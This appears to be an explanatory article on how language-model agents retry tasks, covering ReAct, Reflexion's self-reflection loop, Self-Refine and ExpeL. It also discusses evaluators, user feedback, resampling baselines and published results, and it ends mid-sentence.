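# Reflexion, self-reflection and the use of user feedback by language-model agents across repeated attempts

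## How agents retry a task, and what counts as using feedback

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works on a task by taking actions and observing the results. The model itself only produces text. The software around it carries out commands in that text, such as running a search, opening a file or executing code, and passes the results back to the model. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

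Agents often fail a task and can then try again. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the agent writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. A simpler approach keeps the recent record of the work in the model's context. In everyday use, corrections mostly come from a person who says what is wrong with the result. It is hard to tell whether an agent uses these notes and comments or only benefits from the extra attempts, partly because of how agents work.

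### What the model sees

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Beyond what it learned in training, it can use only its prompt, the text it receives before it generates more. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user.

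If the user replies, the reply is also added to the end of the prompt. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's documentation, gets one, and replies, "That's not bad, but the diagram is missing the bike shed." The next prompt contains the original request, the agent's tool calls with their results, its closing message and the user's complaint, in that order.

A turn is a request and the agent's reply to it, even if the agent used tools hundreds of times in between. An attempt is one complete try at the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". The full record of an attempt, with its thoughts, actions and results in order, is its trajectory. An attempt at a game or a coding test has a clear end, because something scores it. The end is less clear in conversation, but it makes sense to treat the first diagram and the corrected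 one as two attempts at the same task within one conversation. When an agent faces a series of different tasks, an episode is one whole task from start to final result. All the drafts of this diagram belong to one episode, and next week's request to document another project starts a new one. Usage varies, and *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) sometimes uses "episode" for what is called an attempt here.

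### The ReAct loop

Most research on retrying starts from one template, ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, begin with an ordinary agent that at step $t$ receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ on the basis of its context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which is just the history so far. They then let the agent write a thought wherever it could have taken an action. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. Its only effect is to lengthen the context, so that later steps can build on it.

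Yao and colleagues wrote examples by hand to show the model the format. In one, the task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. In the first thought, the agent plans to look up the orogeny, find where the eastern sector extends, and then find that area's elevation range. Its first action is a Wikipedia search. The observation doesn't mention an eastern sector, so in the second thought the agent decides to look for that phrase within the page, and the lookup returns the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns a page listing two different regions. In the next thought, the agent chooses the American one, and a new search returns a range of roughly 1,800 to 7,000 feet. After a last thought, the agent submits that range as its answer.

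So a small amount of retrying already happens inside a single attempt. The ambiguous search result is feedback, and the agent responds by rewording the search, which it can do because the result is still in the prompt.

In the original experiments, ReAct completed 71% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game, with its best set of prompts, compared with 45% for the best set without thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed the ALFWorld performance to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks, rather than to the thoughts. The ReAct template still spread, and according to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), it now dominates practice.

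### What recent context keeps and loses

An agent that has only recent context runs this loop with just the latest part of the history in its prompt, word for word. No person or model has picked out which parts matter. This helps the agent retry because it still has the exact error message and the user's exact words, together with the work they refer to.

A long task can fill a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on long conversations, lists four ways to deal with this: cut the history short, summarise it, retrieve pieces of it when needed, or store it outside the prompt. The crudest way to cut the history is to remove the oldest text first. Unless the software protects them, this removes the user's first instructions and corrections while keeping pages of recent tool output.

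Commercial agents usually summarise the history instead, which engineers call compaction. Codex does this automatically once the history passes a set length. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later, and a user's passing remark seems likely to be one of them. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same tasks with earlier attempts either summarised or left whole. Summarising lowered the success rate by 14.4 percentage points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by 6.1 points on a test of reasoning with specialist knowledge. It made almost no difference on two coding benchmarks.

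Text that stays in the context window may still not help, because models recall material less accurately as the window fills up, an effect known as context rot. Failed actions left in the context may even do harm. Yao and colleagues noticed that ReAct agents sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and *Feedback That Backfires* documents small models repeating a tool call they have just seen fail, even when the feedback on it is perfect. The paper cites earlier work which found that each further copy of a sentence in the prompt raises the odds that a language model will write it again. It also credits Yang (2026) with formalising the related observation that a retry has a higher error rate when the failed attempt is still in context than when the context is clean. Larger models may well avoid repeating the failed call, but for any model, clearing the context to remove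 the bad example also removes the diagnosis. Reflexion is one way around this problem, because it can drop the old transcript and keep a short lesson.

### Where feedback comes from and what form it takes

The environment responds to each action. For example, a search may find no page under a given name and offer similar titles, or a program may crash with an error message. These responses are quick and usually accurate, but each one concerns a single step. A search can return the requested page even when the agent should have searched for something else.

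A verifier judges the attempt as a whole. It may be a set of unit tests for code, an answer key for a quiz, or a second language model with a marking scheme for an essay. Verifiers make mistakes. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy when given a flight-booking problem. The test counted the attempt as a failure, though the solution was better for the customer than the one the test's designers expected.

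The model can also criticise itself by rereading its trajectory and writing down where it went wrong. This takes few resources and no outside help, but the critic may have no more information than the agent had. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes a case in which a tool returns well-formed but false output. Nothing in the context contradicts the failed plan, so the critique tends to restate it.

A user may know things that no test covers, such as what a diagram is for. Yao and colleagues tried an early form of human correction in ALFWorld. A person edited a failing trajectory by deleting one hallucinated sentence from the agent's thoughts and adding some hints to a later thought, and the agent then finished the task. This single example doesn't show how often such edits work, but it suggests that a useful correction can be short.

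User feedback is hard to study because it depends on what the agent has just done. Li and colleagues distinguish static tests, where the transcript is fixed in advance, from interactive ones, where the model's reply changes what comes next. For example, a recorded comment about a missing bike shed doesn't help an agent whose draft includes the shed but lacks the front door. Researchers therefore need someone to react to each new draft. Because people are slow and expensive, researchers often use a simulated user, a second language model told to act as the user.

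The form of feedback varies independently of its source, since a verifier may return one word or a full crash report, and a user may click a thumbs-down or write three paragraphs. A bare pass or fail shows the agent only whether something has to change. An error message or a list of failed tests narrows down where, and it can reveal part of the answer, for instance by printing the output that the test expected. A written comment can also explain what to do instead, though it can be vague or mistaken. A finding that feedback helps is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows who gave the feedback, in what form, and with what knowledge of the right answer.

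### Extra tries without any learning

Suppose an agent solves a certain task 30% of the time and retries whenever it fails, each time from scratch with no memory of earlier attempts. The probability that it fails twice in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it succeeds within two tries 51% of the time. The success rate rises to 66% within three tries, 76% within four, and 83% within five. This curve climbs steeply and then levels off, as you would expect if the agent were learning, but each attempt still has only a 30% chance of success.

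Trying again from scratch is called resampling, and the usual measure of it is Pass@K, the probability of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts. For a single task with success rate $p$,

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - (1-p)^K,$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average of this over all its tasks.

Researchers can't work out the resampling baseline from an agent's average score, because the baseline also depends on how the agent's success rate varies across tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of a benchmark's tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average on the first try is again 30%, but its Pass@5 is only 49%, because extra tries don't help with the tasks it never solves. Researchers therefore have to run independent attempts on the same tasks and count the tasks the agent solves at least once.

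In a comparison in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), the Reflexion agent gets two tries at each task, with a written reflection in between, and the task counts as solved if either try succeeds. According to the paper's appendix, if the reflection is empty, the second try is simply another ReAct run from scratch. To isolate what the reflection adds, one would have to compare the agent's score with the score from two plain ReAct runs. If each run had an independent 30% chance of success, two runs would solve 51% of tasks, so a comparison with a single run would show a 21-point gain even if every reflection were empty.

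Pass@K also overstates how useful an agent is when a person has to check its work. It counts a task as solved if any of the $K$ attempts succeeds, so with five attempts the person may have to check up to five drafts to find a good one. This isn't a problem if a unit test can pick it out. The stricter measure pass^k requires all $k$ attempts to succeed, and the same agent with a 30% success rate scores about 0.2% on it at $k = 5$.

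### Four meanings of "using feedback"

In the example of the user who wanted a bike shed, saying that the agent used the comment could mean at least four things, and an agent can do one without the others.

Retrying with the user's comment might beat resampling, meaning that diagrams drawn after the comment would satisfy the user more often than the same number of fresh diagrams drawn without it. Any claim that feedback helps requires at least this result, which can only be established with the control described above. We would still know little about why the drafts improved, since a bare "no" might have prompted the agent to try something different. Still, the gain from feedback appears to be separate from the gain from more tries. Across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, Yen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between the two, although with so few pairings the uncertainty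 ranges from −0.47 to +0.31.

The next attempt might fix the point the user raised, for example by adding a bike shed to the diagram. When a comment contains several points, incorporation is the share that the next version satisfies. This is closer to what a user means by being listened to. High incorporation doesn't guarantee success, because the user may have overlooked the real problem. It also doesn't prove that the agent used the feedback, because a new draft could include the shed by luck.

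Using feedback might mean keeping earlier fixes. If an early revision added a shed, the shed should still be there in the fourth draft, along with everything that was right in the first. Breaking something during a revision is a regression. An agent can fully incorporate each comment and still make no overall progress if each fix undoes the previous one. Agents that rely on recent context are particularly at risk because the earliest comments are the first to leave the context window.

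Finally, the agent might apply the lesson to a new task. The January 2026 survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* separates "episode-level repair" from "cross-episode generalization", and *Agent-Reflex* argues that reflective methods mostly achieve episode-level repair, because each correction fits only the episode that produced it. For the lesson to carry over, something has to persist after the conversation ends, and recent context alone does not. The agent also has to judge how widely the lesson applies. A user who wanted the bike shed on one diagram may want every outbuilding on the next, or may have cared only about that shed.

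## How Reflexion works, step by step

Reflexion divides the work among three roles. The Actor attempts the task, the Evaluator scores the attempt, and the Self-Reflection model writes a note on what went wrong. The Actor and the Self-Reflection model are both language models, often the same one with different instructions. "Evaluator" is Reflexion's term for a verifier.

### The loop

Shinn and colleagues write the three roles as $M_a$, $M_e$ and $M_{sr}$. On attempt $t$, the Actor works through the task, usually as a ReAct agent, and leaves a trajectory $\tau_t$. The Evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, often just pass or fail:

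$$r_t = M_e(\tau_t).$$

After a failure, the Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any notes already in memory, and writes a new reflection:

$$sr_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, mem).$$

The software adds this to memory, resets the task and starts again. With at most $T$ attempts and room for $\Omega$ notes, the loop looks like this:

```
mem = []
repeat up to T times:
    trajectory = Actor(task, mem)
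    score = Evaluator(trajectory)
    if score is a pass: stop
    note = SelfReflection(trajectory, score, mem)
    mem = the last Ω notes of (mem + note)
```

Shinn and colleagues' printed listing differs slightly. Its loop continues while the attempt has not passed "or" attempts remain, so a failing agent would never stop. They presumably meant "and". The listing also includes a reflection after every attempt, whereas their code generates one only after a failure.

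For the household tasks, Shinn and colleagues' released code prompts the model for "a concise, new plan of action that accounts for your mistake". This wording presupposes a mistake, so if the Evaluator marks a good attempt as a failure, the model will probably invent one.

### What the memory holds

Reflexion's short-term memory is the trajectory of the current attempt, which grows with every action and disappears from the prompt when the attempt ends. Its long-term memory is the list of reflections, which persists across attempts at the same task but doesn't carry over to other tasks.

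Shinn and colleagues kept at most three notes for household tasks and quiz questions, and one for programming, because the prompt also had to hold the instructions, some worked examples and the growing trajectory. Context windows are much larger now, but Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, still kept only three notes to limit the number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes.

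Adding a fourth note removes the first from the prompt. Some of the first note's content may still be kept, because the Self-Reflection model sees the recent notes when it writes the next one and can copy lessons or errors from them.

For the quiz questions, Shinn and colleagues let the experimenter choose what carries over to the agent's next attempt: nothing, the trajectory, the reflection, or both. Carrying over nothing is resampling, and carrying over only the trajectory is a simple form of recent context, so the same code can run Reflexion and its two obvious baselines.

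### Reinforcement without training

Shinn and colleagues call their method "verbal reinforcement". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the rewarded actions more likely. Reflexion leaves the weights alone. Shinn and colleagues define the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action $a_i$ in each situation $s_i$, as

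$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i), \qquad \theta = \{M_a, mem\}.$$

In most work on reinforcement learning, $\theta$ stands for the weights. In Reflexion it also includes the memory, so a new note changes the policy even though the model $M_a$ stays the same. Deleting the note restores the previous policy.

Written reflections have an advantage over scores because they can identify a specific step. A failing score after 30 actions doesn't show which action was to blame, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. In a reflection, the agent can write that action $a_i$ led to the mistakes at $a_{i+1}$ and $a_{i+2}$, and that another action $a_i'$ would have been better. Shinn and colleagues liken this to a "semantic" gradient, after the gradient used in training to calculate which way to adjust each weight.

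The comparison slightly overstates what a reflection does. A training algorithm computes its gradient from the reward, whereas a reflection is the model's guess about why it got that reward, and the agent can only test the guess by trying again. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

### The mug and the desk lamp

The worked example in the Reflexion paper comes from ALFWorld. The agent is in a room with a bed, two desks, six drawers, six shelves and a few other places to look, and its task is to examine a mug with the desk lamp. It decides to find a mug first and then a lamp. After searching the drawers, it goes to desk 1, which holds a credit card, a desk lamp, a laptop, a mug, a pen and a pencil, and picks up the mug.

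The agent now only has to switch on the lamp in front of it. Instead, it writes that it needs to find a lamp and will start with desk 1. It is already at desk 1, so when it tries to go there, the game replies that nothing happens. It moves on to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. It then writes that it has found a desk lamp and tries twice to use it, but nothing happens and the attempt fails.

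In its reflection, the agent wrongly concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The order did no harm, since both objects were on the same desk. The agent failed because it overlooked the lamp and walked away. But it also notes in the reflection that the lamp was on desk 1, and plans to go there first. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1. It still picks up the mug first, contrary to its own advice, then switches on the lamp and succeeds.

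In their caption, Shinn and colleagues accept the agent's explanation. The diagnosis seems to have been wrong, but the note was still useful because it contained a fact the agent needed. The failed trajectory contained the same fact, so the agent might have done just as well with recent context instead of the note, or by trying again and getting lucky.

In another of their examples, the reflection isn't even useful. The agent is asked which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* made one of the actors in the film *Grown-Ups* famous. It finds a cast list for the film that includes Sam Kelly, but then looks up Gorden Kaye, the star of the sitcom, and answers with Kaye's role. Its reflection recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, which the agent has just done. On the second attempt, the agent looks up Sam Kelly instead and gets the answer right.

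A wrong diagnosis can also persist. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, re-examined the public logs of Reflexion's household runs with GPT-3.5. In 16 of the 50 tasks that required any reflection, at least half of the notes after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes on those 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the game restated the real task at the start of every attempt. Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, report a similar mistake in programming. The task was to sum the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list, but the function was named "double_the_difference", and the reflection described the function as one that should double a difference.

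To test whether the notes were harmful, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 household tasks with the memory wiped before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on its first try, both of which involved examining an object under a lamp and had previously taken it seven and eight attempts. It didn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts. However, in the original runs it had needed nine attempts or fewer for ten of those 14 tasks, according to the paper's table, so the rerun doesn't show that the notes were harmful overall.

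An accurate note doesn't guarantee success either. Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that picked out the actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens", the kind of clue the agent with the mug ignored, and gave them to the model to explain. The model then named the right object in 86% of its notes, up from 0%, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks. With ordinary reflections, the newer model GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 notes, and the agent solved two tasks.

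### How each Evaluator can mislead the loop

The agent reflects when the Evaluator scores an attempt as a failure and stops when it scores one as a pass, so errors in the score matter as much as errors in the notes. Shinn and colleagues used three main kinds of Evaluator and also tried a language model as the judge in ALFWorld.

For HotpotQA, a set of quiz questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the Evaluator checks whether the agent's answer exactly matches an answer key, ignoring details such as capital letters and punctuation. This can reject correct answers. In an example from Ozer and colleagues, the question asked for a brewery with its headquarters in Escondido, California. The agent, a variant of Reflexion in which several critics debate each failure, answered "Stone Brewing Co", which the Evaluator rejected because the key had "Stone Brewing". The agent then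 looked for a different answer. On the fifth attempt it was searching for lists of Escondido breweries, and it ran out of actions without answering. Exact match also requires someone to know the answer in advance, so it suits experiments but not questions that people actually need answered.

In ALFWorld, the game reports when the agent has completed the task, but not when it is stuck, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule by hand. The agent stops and reflects if it repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. This rule can't distinguish a confused search from a thorough one. An agent methodically opening drawers to find a mug could reach the limit just before finding it, and would then have to explain a mistake it hadn't made. The rule also lets an agent act on a false belief for 30 steps as long as it varies its actions.

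For programming, the model writes its own unit tests. The software discards any that aren't valid code and keeps up to six of the rest. Failed tests give the model more information than a bare "fail". Dixit and colleagues found repetitive notes on only 4 of 23 programming problems, a lower rate than in the household tasks, but with so few problems the difference could be due to chance.

A model that has misread the problem can write tests with the same misreading. If a faulty program passes these tests, the loop stops and submits it. Shinn and colleagues tried the method on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Of the Python programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. False alarms were much more common. Of the programs that failed the tests, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct, so after a failed test on MBPP,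 the agent was more often than not looking for a bug that didn't exist.

Shinn and colleagues consider a false alarm less harmful than a false pass, because a false pass ends the loop, while after a false alarm the agent may notice that the test is wrong and leave the program alone. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, point out that Reflexion also checked programs against the benchmark's hidden tests before repairing them. This check could protect correct programs from needless repairs, but programmers don't have hidden tests in ordinary work. Chen and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4o, repair programs using only tests the models had written themselves. This worked poorly on basic problems and showed some promise on harder, competition-style ones. Results were promising on both kinds of problem when the models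 weren't told whether the program had passed and instead saw how its variables changed as it ran.

### Self-Refine and ExpeL

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, do without an external Evaluator and without restarting. One model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it, up to four times. Nothing outside the model judges the drafts along the way, so the whole process counts as one attempt. If $x$ is the task, $y_t$ the current draft and $fb_t$ the model's comments on it, the next draft is

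$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \ldots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $p_{\text{refine}}$ contains examples of good revisions, and $\|$ means joining texts end to end. Every earlier draft stays in the prompt, as with recent context. The process ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the model's comments indicate that the draft is good enough.

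This helps when the model can identify what is wrong. Given a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $N$ one by one, the model comments that the loop is slow, suggests the formula $N(N+1)/2$ and rewrites the code. But on maths word problems, ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and its accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by more than 5 points when an outside source could identify wrong answers.

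Madaan and colleagues also found that specific comments worked better than generic ones. When ChatGPT had to rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. Revisions could succeed even when the comments were partly wrong, as was the case for about a third of 35 sampled successes on code and maths answers. In 35 unsuccessful cases, the comment usually proposed the wrong fix (61%) or put the error in the wrong place (33%).

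*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) looks for lessons that hold across tasks. The agent practises on a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails. A language model then compares failed and successful trajectories on the same task, looks for patterns in successes on different tasks, and keeps a list of rules. It can add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with two points, gains one for each edit or upvote, loses one for each downvote, and is deleted at zero. On a new task, the agent sees the full list and the most similar successful trajectories from its practice, and gets a single attempt.

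With that one attempt, ExpeL solved 59% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 54% for Reflexion after three retries. On HotpotQA, ExpeL scored 39% and Reflexion 40%. ExpeL learned from HotpotQA to consider that the answer may be in the observations already made, a rule the agent with the mug also needed.

Reflections were poor material for such rules. When Zhao and colleagues gave the rule-writing model the agent's reflections as well as its trajectories, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%, about the same as plain ReAct at 28%. They suspect that hallucinated reflections misled the model. The note about the lamp shows how this could happen, since it was useful in the same room but suggests a useless general rule, to look for lamps before mugs.

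More recent agents also collect lessons across tasks, with mixed results. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* describes an agent that keeps a bank of strategies and recurring mistakes. Strategies from easier physics puzzles raised its success rate on a harder puzzle to 44%, compared with 11% for ReAct. In *Agent-Reflex*, however, the same model did worse with either Reflexion or ExpeL than without them on the benchmark with the longest tasks.

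### When the signal is a user's remark

Shinn and colleagues designed Reflexion to accept free-form language as feedback, but none of their experiments used remarks from a user. A user could take the Evaluator's place, and the software could pass the user's remark to the Self-Reflection model along with the trajectory. Several parts of the loop would then work less well.

Exact match and unit tests check the whole answer, and the loop ends when the answer passes. User feedback may cover only part of the answer. A user who points out that a diagram is missing a bike shed may not have checked the rest of it, and a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. An agent that relies on user feedback therefore has no clear signal to stop.

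The remark may also be ambiguous. "Make it simpler" could mean fewer buildings or shorter labels. The Self-Reflection model has to pick one meaning when it writes its note, and if the note replaces the user's words, the Actor receives only that interpretation. Keeping the exact remark beside the note would avoid this and add little to the prompt. The limit of three notes is a related problem, because a diagnosis often becomes irrelevant after the next attempt, but a user's request usually still applies.

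If the user's criticism is wrong, the agent faces the same problem as when a unit test fails correct code, and prompting it to explain its mistake makes it more likely to agree. The agent can inspect a faulty test, but with a user it may have to ask what they meant or tell them that it disagrees.

Finally, the task may not restart. ALFWorld put the mug back on desk 1 before the second attempt, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez adapted Reflexion to a smart home, where an agent controls real devices and a failed action may already have changed something. A language model checks the trajectory after every action for signs of confusion or repeated errors, and the agent's reflections go straight into the running trajectory, which still contains the failed actions. The adaptation showed little benefit when the agent had to control several devices at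 once, but some promise in recovering from failures such as outages.

The printed algorithm multiplies the verdicts, each 1 or 0, into a running score and calls for a reflection whenever the score is 0. After one 0, the score stays at 0, so the agent would reflect after every later action even if it had fixed the problem. An agent that works from a user's complaints would need a way to mark a complaint as resolved.

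## What Reflexion's inventors found

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on household tasks, quiz questions, programming problems and online shopping. A program scored every attempt. The researchers revised the paper heavily between its first version in March and the final version in October, and some details of the experiments appear in only one of the two.

### Household tasks

Reflexion did best in ALFWorld, where Shinn and colleagues tested it on 134 tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge. The agent ran on GPT-3, with two worked examples in its prompt, and after each round it retried the tasks it had failed. A task counted as solved from the first success onwards, so the score could not fall.

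The comparison agent was plain ReAct with the same model and examples. When it got stuck or ran out of actions, the software reset the room and the agent started again without a note on the failed attempt. This resampling gave the experiment the control it needed. Shinn and colleagues say they wanted to separate self-improvement from "simple probabilistic success over time".

On a single attempt, the agent solved 63% of the tasks. ReAct alone reached about 75% and stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts. With reflections, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks (97%) after 12 attempts. On the task with the mug and the desk lamp, the reflecting agent succeeded on its second attempt and ReAct alone on its sixth.

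One round without progress is weak evidence that an agent can't improve any further. ReAct had about 34 tasks unsolved. If it had a 2% chance of solving each of them per attempt, a round with no new successes would happen about half the time. But at that rate, five more rounds would add only about three tasks, and Reflexion was ahead by about 30, so an unlucky stopping point can't explain the gap.

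The gap may not carry over to other models, though. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-4o mini six attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. Plain retries reached 74.6%, almost exactly the 2023 figure, but retries with reflections reached only 76.1%. The reflecting agent solved 15 tasks that plain retries missed, but missed 13 that they solved. Six attempts is half the original number, but this agent stopped improving after the third.

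### Quiz questions

For HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues drew random samples of 100 questions and tried three kinds of agent. The ReAct agent had to search Wikipedia for the facts. Another agent received the relevant passages and only had to reason its way to an answer, in a single step. The last kind also answered in a single step, but had to rely on what the model already knew. The final version of the paper lists scores by model for the agents that searched or received passages:

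| Model | Searching, baseline | Searching, with Reflexion | Passages supplied, baseline | Passages supplied, with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% | 60% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 38% | 57% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | 68% | 80% |

With 100 questions, each percentage point is one question, so the gains range from 12 to 25 questions. Shinn and colleagues label the scores pass@1, which normally means one attempt per question. But the Reflexion agent had several attempts, and the software checked its answer against the answer key after each one.

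When a question has only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong reveals the other. One of the paper's examples asks which of two singers, Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty, has been a member of more bands. The agent, which has neither passages nor a search tool here, credits Craig with six bands and Doherty with seven, answers "Pete Doherty" and learns that this is wrong. On the second attempt, it writes that it has done some research, credits both singers with seven bands, and concludes that the answer is Craig. This matches the answer key, but the agent's reasoning doesn't support it.

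In the March version, the ReAct agent retried the questions it had missed for seven rounds without reflections and got no more of them right. Over the same number of rounds, the Reflexion agent's accuracy rose from 32% to 54% (the abstract says 51%). If the ReAct result is typical, nearly all of the gain came from the reflections.

The inventors' result probably isn't typical. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o mini retry 100 HotpotQA questions with no memory of earlier attempts, its score rose from 36% to 50% within five attempts, compared with 49% when it used reflections. The reflecting agent was one or two questions ahead on the second, third and fourth attempts, but not on the fifth.

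Ozer and colleagues replicated the rise under Reflexion with GPT-3.5 Turbo, getting 44% after five attempts, against 32% for ReAct. This 12-point gain matches the one in Shinn and colleagues' final table for the same model. It looks like a partial failure because Ozer and colleagues compare it with the March paper's increase from 34% to 51%. There is still dispute over how much of such a gain the agent would have made just by retrying.

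### Is the last attempt enough?

The main alternative to Reflexion in everyday use is an agent that keeps its earlier work in its context. In *Verbal RL via Self-Reflection*, slides for a June 2023 talk, Shinn (2023) asks, "Is episodic memory enough for self-improvement?" Episodic memory here means the trajectory of the last attempt.

Shinn and colleagues tested what reflection contributes with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its effect. The agents answered HotpotQA questions with the passages supplied. One agent retried with no memory, another saw its latest trajectory, and a third saw its latest trajectory and also wrote a reflection on it. The agent that wrote reflections scored 8 percentage points higher than the one that saw only its trajectory.

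An example from the paper shows what a good reflection can add. The agent must say in what field a Nepalese politician holds a master's degree. According to the supplied text, the degree is in engineering, and universities award such degrees "in the field of science" and related subjects. The agent first answers "Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine", then corrects this to "Engineering" on its second attempt. Its reflection attributes the mistake to reading the question as being about a category of degrees instead of one specific degree. This diagnosis is accurate and doesn't appear in the transcript of the first attempt. However, one example can't show whether the agent needed the diagnosis, because it could also see its wrong answer during the second attempt.

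This ablation is the most relevant result in the paper for anyone choosing between written lessons and recent context, but it is small. If the sample was again 100 questions, the 8-point gain is eight questions. Whether that is significant depends on how many questions each agent solved that the other missed, which the paper doesn't report. If the reflecting agent solved eight that the other missed and lost none, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If it solved 12 and lost four, the net gain would be the same, but the probability would be about 8%. In Bai and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the losses nearly cancelled the gains.

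Recent context was also easy to use in this task, which was unusual for an agent because each trajectory consisted of one thought and one answer. After 30 actions in ALFWorld, a transcript is long enough that a short note could help by directing attention to the right line, or hurt by leaving that line out.

The 8 points could also have come from extra reasoning, which the reflecting agent did between attempts and the agent with only the trajectory didn't. Having the second agent think for equally long before answering would have shown whether the gain came from the lesson or the extra thinking. Many current models already reason at length before they answer, so a written reflection might add less now.

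### Programming

In the programming experiments, the agent stops when its program passes tests that it wrote itself, and then submits that one program. Shinn and colleagues argue that this makes the result comparable to a single try, which is fair as long as the benchmark's hidden tests play no part in the loop. They compared Reflexion with one program from GPT-4 on each problem. They also recorded how often the agent's own tests were misleading:

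| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed the agent's tests | Correct, among programs that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |
| LeetCode, hard problems | 7.5% | 15.0% | not given | not given |

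The best-known result is the rise from 80% to 91% on HumanEval in Python, or about 18 more of the benchmark's 164 problems solved. Ozer and colleagues got a similar result, rising from 81.7% to 89.4% with a single retry. The LeetCode score doubled, but only from three to six of the set's 40 problems. Shinn and colleagues chose LeetCode problems published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions.

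On MBPP in Python, Reflexion did worse than GPT-4 alone. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to the much higher rate of false passes, in which a wrong program passes the agent's own tests and the loop ends.

False passes explain why Reflexion might fail to improve on GPT-4 alone better than they explain why it would do worse. If the agent's first program is wrong but passes its tests, the agent submits a wrong program, but so would GPT-4 alone. Reflexion can only score below that baseline by turning correct programs into wrong ones. False alarms could cause this when a correct program fails a faulty test and the agent rewrites it into a wrong program that passes.

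The rest of the table fits this account. MBPP in Rust had about the same rate of false passes as MBPP in Python, yet Reflexion raised the Rust score by 4.5 points. The Python version differed in having the highest rate of false alarms in the table. However, if Reflexion always checked programs against the hidden tests before repairing them, as Chen and colleagues reported, it would not have changed correct programs, and the three-point fall in Python would have to be a chance difference between two runs of GPT-4.

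The table lacks a score for GPT-4 writing several programs from scratch and submitting the first that passes its own tests, without reflection. Shinn and colleagues list scores for CodeT, a method that samples many programs and chooses among them using tests the model wrote, but only with older models. So the gain on HumanEval could come partly from having tests and several tries.

They looked into this with a second ablation, on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust:

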